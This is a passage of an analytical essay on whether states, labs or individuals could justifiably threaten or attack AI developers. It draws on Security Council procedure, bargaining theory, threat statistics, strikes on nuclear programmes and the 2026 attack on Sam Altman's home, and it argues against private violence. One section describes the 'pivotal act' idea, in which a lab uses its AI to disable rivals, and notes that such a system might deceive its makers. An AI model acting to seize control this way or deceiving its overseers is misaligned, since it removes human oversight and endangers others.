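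The philosopher Steven Lee (2005), in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, disputed Buchanan and Keohane's argument that preventive force can sometimes be justified. McMahan's objection to Doyle's proposed institutions also applies to Buchanan and Keohane's proposal.

With AI, the review afterwards would also be much harder than it was in Iraq. Reviewers could check whether a project existed, how capable its models were and what safeguards it had. But the attack would have stopped the project, so they could not observe whether it would have ended in catastrophe. They could judge only whether the attacker's fear had been reasonable, which Buchanan and Keohane allow for. And if states wrongly blocked an attack and everyone died, nobody would be left to penalise them.

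### When the Developers have a veto

The Security Council may authorise force against any "threat to the peace", a broader category than an armed attack. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, so it could probably say the same of dangerous AI research. But either decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

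The United States could therefore veto force against OpenAI, and China could veto force against DeepSeek. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in some votes on peaceful settlement, but not in votes on force. So the Council could authorise an attack on a latecomer such as North Korea while the two leading Developers protected their own companies.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one member can block an action that all the others think is right. The political scientist Inis Claude defended the veto in the UN Security Council by comparing it to an electrical fuse. He thought it safer for the Council to be unable to act when the great powers disagree sharply. That defence applies well here, because an order to bomb American data centres would be an order to fight the United States. The veto prevents the Council from giving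 that order, but it also leaves the research to continue.

An attacker with a veto could also block the review of its own conduct. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane adapt a proposal that the international lawyer Thomas Franck had made about Iraq. Before any attack, the Council could agree to treat votes on the reviewers, their report and any penalties as procedural, because procedural votes can't be vetoed. But the permanent members have long claimed a right to veto the decision that something is procedural, so all five would have to accept the rule first. They would be more likely to accept it before any of them had an attack to defend.

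The coalition of democracies would be a poor substitute. If China were the Developer, the United States would help judge a rival it was racing. If the United States were the Developer, many of the judges would be allies that depend on it for defence, and China would have no seat. A panel that excluded both countries would be more impartial, but it could not easily make either obey.

Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of the coalition themselves and came to prefer agreements in which a state authorises chosen states in advance to intervene if a clearly defined event occurs. They were thinking mainly of fragile democracies that feared a coup. A related rule in the African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In January 2016, however, its leaders decided not to send troops to Burundi without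 that government's consent. An equivalent agreement on AI would require the United States and China to let others shut down projects on their territory, as the MIRI draft would.

The UN General Assembly can also recommend action when a veto has blocked the Council, under a procedure it adopted in 1950. Its recommendations are not binding, and lawyers dispute whether they can make an attack legal. But every member has a vote, so a government whose people are at risk from foreign research could at least have a say.

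For now, no institution could realistically authorise force against either of the leading Developers. An Objector can fairly say that the lack of authorisation proves little about its case, since the Developer it accuses can block the process, but this doesn't make the Objector's own judgement any more reliable. The Objector could still publish its evidence, ask uninvolved states to assess it and deposit compensation. If it refused to do any of this, others would have good reason to doubt its case.

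### A laboratory that plans to stop its rivals

Some people who fear AI have proposed that a careful company should build the first very powerful system and use it to shut down every other project. They call this a "pivotal act". In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch set out their reasoning and criticised it. By his account, they believe artificial general intelligence could cause human extinction unless its makers take great care. Even if the first group builds it safely, they argue, someone will eventually build an unsafe one if others carry on, so the first group should use its system to disable the others' hardware.

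Critch accepts that the danger is real and that somebody has to stop unsafe projects, but he denies that the company has to do it. Before the company could overpower its rivals, it would probably have other surprising abilities that it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

He also thinks that planning such an act would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Other companies would hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their safety and race harder. The company would struggle to cooperate with anyone, and its own staff would begin to distrust one another as the company grew. If it obtained a powerful system, it would be under pressure to use it quickly, before its rivals could respond. The system might also deceive its makers about what it was doing.

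Critch thinks humanity should have some way to shut down AI by force in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones to prepare it. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together. This takes more coordination than a single act but involves less extreme risks.

His argument depends on outsiders reacting in time. If only a few weeks separated the first safe system from the first unsafe one, a demonstration might not produce a law soon enough. But a company that used its system to shut down its rivals would be judging their safety itself, and it would be the only Developer left. Its rivals could hardly tell this from an attempt to take power, and they would be right to ask who had checked that the company's own system was safe.

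### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The attack on Altman's San Francisco home, which prompted Yudkowsky's essay, took place in April 2026. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texas man of the attack and say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill the people inside. He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

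Nobody was hurt in the attack at Sam Altman's home. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* reports that the defence called the case a "property crime, at best", while authorities said the suspect warned of "impending extinction" and threatened AI executives in his writings.

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that anyone who truly expects extinction should approve of such attacks. They conclude that the belief must be insincere, or that spreading it is irresponsible. Yudkowsky answers in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a belief is not false merely because someone could use it to justify violence. The belief also does not justify violence that would fail. Killing puppies will not cure a child's cancer, however certain the parent is that the child has it. Yudkowsky adds that people in 1945 who feared nuclear war did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove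 their sincerity.

One reader thought the comparison with puppies missed how an attacker would reason. Altman does influence AI, so an attacker might believe that harming him would gain time. But OpenAI could replace him, as Yudkowsky expects Google would replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he tried to close the lab.

The objection can't rest only on the likelihood that an attack would fail, or it would disappear whenever someone thought they had found one that would work. A private attacker also has no authority. He hears no defence, answers to no court until after he has acted, and decides for billions of people who never chose him. The unilateralist's curse is far worse for individuals than for states because there are so many more individuals. If a million people each claimed a right to use violence against AI companies, and each had an independent one in a million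 chance of using it wrongly, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

Another reader replied that people with no other recourse will defend themselves, and cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I. Parliament, however, was an assembly that claimed to defend established law, and Americans who fear AI have other recourse, since they can vote, sue, publish and organise. The Kenyan farmer from the earlier discussion of consent can't vote in America, but he hasn't appointed an American attacker to act for him.

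Violence could also destroy the support that a law would need. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that companies would cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security risks. Governments would make more decisions about AI in secret, and Chinese officials would refuse to deal with a movement they associated with violence. Executives who feared for their lives might even speed up their research.

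These are predictions, and one commenter doubted that attacks would damage the movement's reputation, because radical environmentalists' attacks have not done much harm to ordinary environmental groups. But the movement against superintelligence is smaller and newer than environmentalism, and a few attacks could define it for people who had never heard of it. Another commenter pointed out that people who support terrorism are unlikely to correct mistakes in public, so weak arguments against terrorism may survive.

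### Research on violent and nonviolent movements

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, but he gives no figures. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They think the main reason is that far more people will join a peaceful campaign. Chenoweth later found that both kinds had become less successful, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones succeeding since 2010.

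These campaigns tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence, which makes them different from a campaign for an AI law or an attack by one person. Some critics also question Chenoweth and Stephan's classification, because many of the campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004.

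Research on democracies is more relevant to AI laws, but its results are mixed. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. He estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided that year's election. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot.

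The attack on Altman's home was more like terrorism than a riot. Max Abrahms (2006) examined 28 groups that the American government listed as terrorist organisations and found that they achieved their policy aims only 7% of the time. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved their aims least often.

One of Yudkowsky's readers reviewed the research on protests. He was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Another reader answered that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence, and that successful violent movements can frighten people out of calling them violent. Both problems could bias the results, but neither is a reason to think that violence would help here. A terrorist campaign is a poor way to get the legislative votes and cooperation between governments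 that a ban on superintelligence needs.

### Pressure that leaves others free to refuse

In September 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing towards superintelligence, but neither company did. A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* called hunger strikes "borderline violent" because a death would place enormous guilt on the people who build AI.

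Guilt alone doesn't take away anyone's freedom to refuse, and the strikers risk only their own health. But a hunger strike can become coercive if others will take revenge for a striker's death. In 1932 Mohandas Gandhi fasted against a British plan to give India's "untouchables" separate elections. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, gave way, partly because he feared attacks on his people if Gandhi died, and he later bitterly condemned the fast. The AI strikers had no followers who would have taken revenge if they died.

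Resigning leaves the company even freer, since it can hire someone else. It also largely avoids the unilateralist's curse, because an employee who leaves by mistake mostly harms himself. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, he decided only for himself, whereas an earlier decision of his had affected everyone. In 1939 he thought of a way to make an atomic bomb, and by telling colleagues about it he helped to start Britain's bomb project, according to Bostrom and colleagues.

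A resignation can still reveal something useful. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought refusing might cost his family about 85% of its wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, which made it easier for other former employees to warn the public.

Employees have more influence when they act together. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless its board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. Employees can therefore force a company to change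 course, but they may use that power to protect a leader whom others think is moving too fast.

In July 2026 AI company employees issued another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". An employer can ignore a letter, but it has to consider whether the people who signed will leave. If most of a laboratory's researchers refused to work on a dangerous training run, they could delay it without attacking anyone. Their refusal would be a threat under the neutral definition of coercion, because it would leave the company worse off than it expected. It would seldom be wrongful, though, since a company has no right to make people work for it. The pressure would fall unevenly, because employees in China would risk more by protesting publicly, and an American company's Chinese rivals might gain from the delay.

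## Whether threats lead to settlements or to wars

Russell publicly leaned toward the view that Stalin would give in to an ultimatum, but privately he expected a war. People who argue about threats over AI also have to guess whether the other side would give in or fight. Political scientists have a theory of why rivals should almost always be able to find a settlement and why they often fail to. They have also tallied the outcomes of a few hundred past threats.

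### Why both sides should prefer some deal to war

War uses up lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree on its outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most explanations of war ignore this. A leader may expect to gain more from a war than she loses, but she would do even better with a deal that gave her the same gains without the losses.

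He imagines two states that must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

In the general version, the prize is worth 1 and state A would win a war with probability *p*. War would cost A the amount *c* and B the amount *d*, so it is worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *d* to B. Both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d* to war. This bargaining range is *c* + *d* wide, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. A stronger army moves the range in that state's favour but doesn't close it.

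In the numerical example about AI, both parties also prefer a wide range of settlements to fighting. They prefer inspected research to fighting if the Objector pays the Developer up to 29.0 or the Developer pays the Objector up to 51.5. They prefer even full-speed research to fighting if the Developer pays the Objector between 16.2 and 54.9, provided the Objector thinks money can make up for a risk of mass death.

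The two sides in the example have risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and they still have room for a deal. Disagreement about who would win a war is a bigger obstacle. If both of Fearon's states were certain of victory, war would be worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 could satisfy both.

Something similar could happen over AI. Suppose the Developer values full-speed research at 100 and thinks a war would cost it 40 but might leave its project running. The Objector, which expects an attack to end the danger, would pay at most 30 for a halt. If the Developer thinks its project has more than a 70% chance of surviving, it expects to gain more than 30 by fighting, and they can't agree on a halt.

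Some disputes seem to allow no compromise because the thing in dispute can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian war of 1870, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon argues that states can usually settle such disputes by paying each other or bringing in other issues, and that domestic politics normally stops them from doing so. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of trust. If two states could rely on each other to respect a coin toss, they could toss for the throne. An Objector who thinks any superintelligence would be fatal may see nothing to divide, but the parties could still bargain over the length of a pause and who pays for it.

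### Bluffing about the cost of war

A state rarely knows how much its rival would suffer in a war or how much suffering the rival would put up with. Suppose A thinks a war would cost B between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely. A war would cost A $20, and each side would have an even chance of winning. If A asks for $50 of the $100, B will always accept. If A asks for $60, B will fight whenever a war would cost it less than $10, so there is a 25% chance of war.

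The larger demand is still better for A. It gives A a 75% chance of $60 and a 25% chance of a war worth $30, or $52.50 on average. A rational state would therefore accept a 25% chance of war to gain an average of $2.50.

B can't solve the problem by telling A how much a war would hurt B. B would claim to be ready to fight whether or not that was true, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in a game like this one, statements that carry no penalty in themselves change neither the demand nor the risk of war. To be believed, a state that is willing to fight has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can start the war it was meant to prevent.

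States may also fight to protect a reputation. Fearon suggests that Finland and the Chechens fought much stronger opponents partly to show that they would be hard to subdue. A Developer may refuse every demand for the same reason.

AI research makes honest communication harder. The Developer knows more than anyone else about how far its project has advanced, and has reason to understate this to an Objector and exaggerate it to investors. The Objector may know a way into the Developer's computers, but if it proves this, the Developer will fix the flaw. Fearon notes the same difficulty with ordinary war plans, since telling an enemy how you would beat it makes you less likely to win. A weapon that can be displayed openly, such as a missile, is therefore more useful for bargaining than a secret flaw in a data centre's cooling system.

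### Promises that a stronger state can break

Rivals who know everything about each other may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger. Suppose A and B have to divide $100 every year for ten years, and whoever wins a war gets all the remaining money. The war again costs each side $20. This year they are evenly matched, but from next year A would have a 90% chance of winning.

If B fights now, it can expect half of $1,000, minus $20, or $480. If it waits, A could give it at most the whole $100 this year. Next year, fighting would be worth only 0.1 × $900 − $20 = $70 to B, so A would have no reason to leave it more than that for the remaining nine years. Waiting would therefore give B at most $170, so it attacks. Yet an even split every year would give each side $500, which is better than war for both. A would promise that split, but B knows that nobody could stop A from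 breaking the promise next year.

Fearon argues that this is how preventive wars happen between rational states. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. He thinks such fears made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, because Russia's army was growing and a stronger Russia could have broken any promise to behave moderately in the Balkans.

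A Developer close to superintelligence would be in A's position, except that its power would grow more and faster. It might sincerely offer to share the benefits and admit inspectors, but it could expel them once it had the system. A pause creates the same problem in reverse, because if the Developer stops while the Objector continues its own research, the Developer may soon be the weaker side.

A rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. A Developer could put some of its chips under joint control before it became too strong to need an agreement. But a concession can also shift power to the side that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and a war followed.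 A Developer may similarly fear admitting inspectors, because they would learn which buildings to bomb.

A first-strike advantage can also make peace hard to keep. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either side, so no split of the $100 can give both sides as much as they would expect from attacking first. The same is true whenever the chance is above 70%. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare, and that smaller ones mainly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept. Sabotage that works only until the victim discovers it might be one of the rare cases.

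None of this predicts whether a particular crisis will end in war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since states with secrets and reasons to bluff usually stay at peace. It compares explaining why one crisis became a war to explaining why a coin landed heads.

### What happened after 210 threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases in which one or more states told another to change something it was doing or give up something it held, and threatened force if it refused. The target fully complied in 87 of them.

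| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| With a show of force, such as mobilising troops | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger spent more on its armed forces than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other threats | 177 | 45.8% |

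The difference between threats with and without a show of force fits Fearon's point that words alone are unconvincing. The poor results of stronger states are more surprising. Sechser has suggested that a target has more reason to resist a strong challenger because it expects further demands if it gives in. If so, the assurance that Schelling thought a target needs would matter most when the Objector is much stronger.

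These figures are less informative about compromise than they seem. A threat counts as a failure if the target met only some of the demands. If the Objector demanded a halt and the Developer agreed to inspections, for example, that partial compliance would be counted as a failure. The variables Sechser describes also leave out what the challenger offered in return, so the success rates combine bare threats with threats that came with a reward.

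The cases also differ greatly from a dispute between the United States and China over AI. More than half involved territory. One major power threatened another in only 20 of the 242 pairings of challenger and target. Sechser left out threats against companies and other non-state groups, so a threat against OpenAI would not qualify. He also left out demands to drop a policy that had not yet taken effect, which would probably exclude a warning not to start a particular training run.

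### Whether nuclear weapons make threats work

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, concluded that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for compellence, which suggests that the size of the possible harm does not decide these disputes. They argue that a threat works better if the challenger could take what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons would destroy a disputed city rather than capture it, and a state that used them over a minor quarrel would face a severe diplomatic backlash.

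Their later chapter *Standoffs* (2017) tests this on Sechser's cases with a stricter standard, under which a threat succeeds only if the target voluntarily meets every demand and the challenger uses no force. Nuclear challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. Nuclear challengers facing a target without nuclear weapons succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. After adjusting for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference in success rates between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers.

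Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had found earlier that nuclear states tend to win crises more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann think the difference comes partly from a database in which about 85% of the crises contain no coercive threat. Studies using this database also tend to count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq rejected the American ultimatum and the United States had to fight.

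Threats over AI would meet one of the two conditions better than the other. A state can't capture a rival's research the way it captures a town, since the people who did the work can repeat it. But it may be able to disrupt the work with little effort, using a cyberattack. A threat of sabotage might therefore be more believable than a threat to bomb a nuclear power, even though sabotage would do much less damage.

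### The threats nobody counts

Suppose strong states have 100 disputes with weaker ones. In 60 of them, the weaker state expects a threat and gives in before the strong state makes one. The strong states make threats in the other 40, and the weaker state gives in in 8 of those. A researcher who counted only explicit threats would report a success rate of 20%, although the strong states got what they wanted in 68 of the 100 disputes.

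This kind of selection could explain why stronger and nuclear-armed states seem to do badly. It can also make threats look more effective than they are, because leaders avoid threats that they expect to fail. Sechser excluded unspoken demands so that both sides would have understood what the challenger wanted. This makes his cases easier to compare but leaves out those in which the target gave in to an unspoken demand.

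In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states had picked harder fights. If they had, a larger share of their demands than of other states' should have been about territory or the target's leadership. The share was 51% for nuclear states and 72% for others. Many of the nuclear states' failed demands should have been easy to concede, such as the American demand in 1968 that North Korea release the crew of the USS *Pueblo*. A statistical model of both the decision to threaten and the outcome gave similar results.

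Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that neither side of the debate has dealt adequately with selection. When both states could have avoided a crisis, those that stay in are usually well matched, so their weapons don't predict who will win. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has no chance to stay out, so a nuclear advantage should help the challenger. Their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley questioned whether some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results depend on which state they label the challenger, and gave the Cuban missile crisis as an example.

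The count is therefore poor evidence either that threats never work or that they work without leaving a record. A supporter of threats over AI can always argue that the most effective ones leave no record, but would need other evidence that such threats exist.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for using force against research. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons.

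In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A history of violent conflict between the two states made an attack more likely. Researchers reproduced that result in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculations but does not test the choice of cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States were willing to accept serious consequences if they thought the other side might use a nuclear weapon or become more aggressive once it had one.

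If AI followed this pattern, a Developer could not rely on the threat of retaliation to protect its data centres from a badly frightened rival. But the study explains when states attack, not whether attacking works. Threats can also distort its sample, because a government that gives up the idea of a bomb for fear of attack never builds facilities that could be attacked. Historians also learn that a state seriously considered a strike only if somebody opens the archives.

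The best-known cases are few, but they show something the statistics leave out, which is what each side asked for and what it offered.

| Case | Demand | Offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | None made directly to China | None beyond a place in the test ban treaty | No attack, and a Chinese bomb |
| Iraq, 1979–81 | Israel asked France and Italy to stop supplying Iraq | Less dangerous reactor fuel, from France | An Israeli air strike and a larger, secret programme |
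| North Korea, 1994 | Stop producing plutonium and admit inspectors | Fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations | A freeze that lasted eight years |
| Iran, 2013–15 | Limit enrichment and admit inspectors | Relief from sanctions | An agreement that the United States left in 2018 |
| Iran, 2025–26 | End enrichment | Relief from sanctions | War in June 2025 and again in February 2026 |

### China in 1963–64

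President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his advisers did. In July 1963, Averell Harriman was in Moscow negotiating the test ban treaty. Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

Under President Johnson, American officials continued to study an attack. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, because China would be too weak to use them without inviting its own destruction. A strike might miss hidden facilities and would probably only delay the programme. In September the president and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack at that time. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

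The disaster Kennedy feared didn't happen. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and has never used a nuclear weapon in war. This supports the view that governments exaggerate what a rival will do with a new technology. It is less reassuring about accidents, because Kennedy feared what Chinese leaders would choose to do.

The case also shows that a state can accept what it once thought intolerable without making a threat it would have to carry out. The United States had not given China an ultimatum, so it didn't lose face when China tested the bomb.

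### Osirak in 1981

Israel and Iraq were formally at war and had no diplomatic relations, so Israel pressed the suppliers of Iraq's Osirak reactor instead of bargaining with Iraq. In 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli, damaged the reactor's core at a French port. France offered Iraq a fuel much harder to use in a bomb, but Iraq insisted on the original one. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor.

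Israel's 1981 air strike destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq's weapons effort then grew. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, from Iraqi sources, that the reactor had been poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that before the attack Iraq had neither firmly decided to build a bomb nor organised a programme to do so. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme based on enriched uranium, which can be produced without a reactor. By a widely cited estimate, the programme's staff rose from about 400 to 7,000. Western governments learned how large it was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

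Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor say that it closed the plutonium route and delayed an Iraqi bomb by ten years. Without it, they argue, Iraq might have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait. Nobody can rule this out, but much of the later reduction in the Iraqi nuclear threat came from a war that Iraq started for other reasons and from the inspections that followed.

After an attack on a large data centre, a Developer might move its work to sites that were harder to watch, and would have a new reason to finish it.

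### North Korea in 1994

In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Pentagon prepared a plan to strike the site. The Clinton administration thought a strike might start a war that would kill hundreds of thousands of people in South Korea, so it pursued sanctions first. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

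On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing sending more troops to Korea, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung had told him that North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme and negotiate. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut down its reactor and let inspectors monitor the shutdown. The United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year, two reactors less suited to making bombs, and steps towards normal relations.

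The threat may have helped produce the deal, but so did the offer, and Carter gave Kim a way to accept without seeming to surrender. Each side could also do terrible harm to the other's allies or people. In Fearon's terms, war would have been so destructive that there was plenty of room for a bargain.

The parties to the agreement then delayed or broke some of their promises. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, so shipments often arrived late. Construction of the new reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

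An eight-year delay is valuable if someone uses it to find something better, and eight years would be a very long time for AI. But the case suggests that parties who reach an agreement under the threat of war may not keep meeting its terms once the crisis has passed.

### Iran from 2015 to 2026

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers followed years of sanctions, sabotage and Israeli threats to attack. Washington had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%, far below the level needed for a bomb, and to let inspectors monitor its facilities.

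Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the deal in May 2018, saying it was too weak and too short, and restored the sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

In 2025 Trump offered Iran new nuclear talks, set a deadline of about two months and threatened military action. American negotiators eventually demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the international inspectors, who could no longer verify where its enriched uranium was.

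The talks resumed in February 2026. On 28 February, two days after a meeting in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, but the first talks under it, in Islamabad, ended without an agreement.

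The later demand went further than the one that had worked in 2015, and the government making it had already abandoned the earlier bargain. Iranian leaders had reason to doubt that full compliance would end the pressure. The two attacks added to that doubt because both came during negotiations.

Libya's experience supports the same conclusion. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations, and in 2011 NATO bombed his forces during the uprising in which he was killed. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming. An Objector that wants a Developer to stop therefore has to make a believable promise as well as a believable threat, and its treatment of earlier Developers will affect whether anyone trusts it.

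These cases can't show how often threats succeed, because people remember them for being dramatic. Two of them did produce settlements, although the promises didn't last in either case. In both, the threatening side accepted a limit instead of complete surrender and offered something valuable in exchange.

### Attacks on commercial data centres

During the war of 2026, military attacks also hit the kind of building that an Objector might threaten. Amazon's cloud computing division said that on 1 March drones struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Banks and other businesses in the region lost services. Iranian media later said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the American military.

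The attacks were part of a war over other matters, so they are weak evidence about whether a threat to data centres could stop AI research. But they show that a state much weaker than the United States can damage an American company's data centres with cheap drones, at least when the buildings are within range. Air defences in the Gulf stopped many, but not all, of the drones and missiles.

They also show how limited the damage can be. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and many could. A company training a large model would find this harder, because it needs many chips working closely together, but it could keep copies of the partly trained model elsewhere and resume later. An Objector would have to hit many sites, or keep hitting them, to cause more than a delay. Each attack would also hurt hospitals, banks and others using the same building.

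### When the other side can undo what you do

Climate research offers a cleaner model of the choice between settlement and conflict. Some scientists have proposed solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. It may be so cheap that the country wanting the most cooling could set the temperature for everyone. In *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (2019), Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz ask what would change if other countries could cancel the cooling, for example by releasing a warming gas.

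They find that the ability to counter cooling with warming stops one country from imposing its choice, but the result may be better or worse than before. The countries may cool the planet together by an agreed amount, sign a moratorium on intervention, or clash, with one cooling and the other warming at great expense. The outcome depends largely on how far apart their preferred temperatures are.

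A simplified version shows why. Country A wants 2 degrees of cooling and country B wants none. Each country's loss is the square of the gap between actual and desired cooling, plus half the square of its own effort, measured in degrees.

| Outcome | A's loss | B's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cools by 1.33 degrees and B can't respond | 1.33 | 1.78 | 3.11 |
| Clash: A cools by 2.4 degrees and B warms by 1.6 | 4.32 | 1.92 | 6.24 |
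| Moratorium | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| A cools by an agreed 1 degree | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

Before B can respond, A has no reason to accept a limit. Once B can respond, both countries prefer either a moratorium or an agreed degree of cooling to a clash. The moratorium is ideal for B but leaves the two countries worse off in total than when A acted alone. The agreed degree of cooling leaves them better off in total than either of those outcomes. If they fail to agree, B ends up slightly worse off than when it couldn't respond, because each country keeps increasing its effort to cancel the other's.

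The ability to sabotage a rival's AI project, on which MAIM relies, could have the same mixed effect. It gives the Developer a reason to negotiate, but it also gives both sides a way to escalate. Conditions in the model favor a settlement more than those in the AI dispute, because the countries in the model know each other's preferences and can measure the temperature. An Objector and a Developer would have to bargain over a danger they estimate differently, in a system that only the Developer can inspect, and neither could reverse a loss of control.

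## What would make a settlement fair

In the numerical example, both sides would prefer inspected research to war, even if either had to pay the other a lot for it. They avoid war only if they can agree on the payment. Each will probably ask for what it considers fair, and they will disagree about what is fair because they disagree about what each was entitled to before the talks began.

### One agreement at three prices

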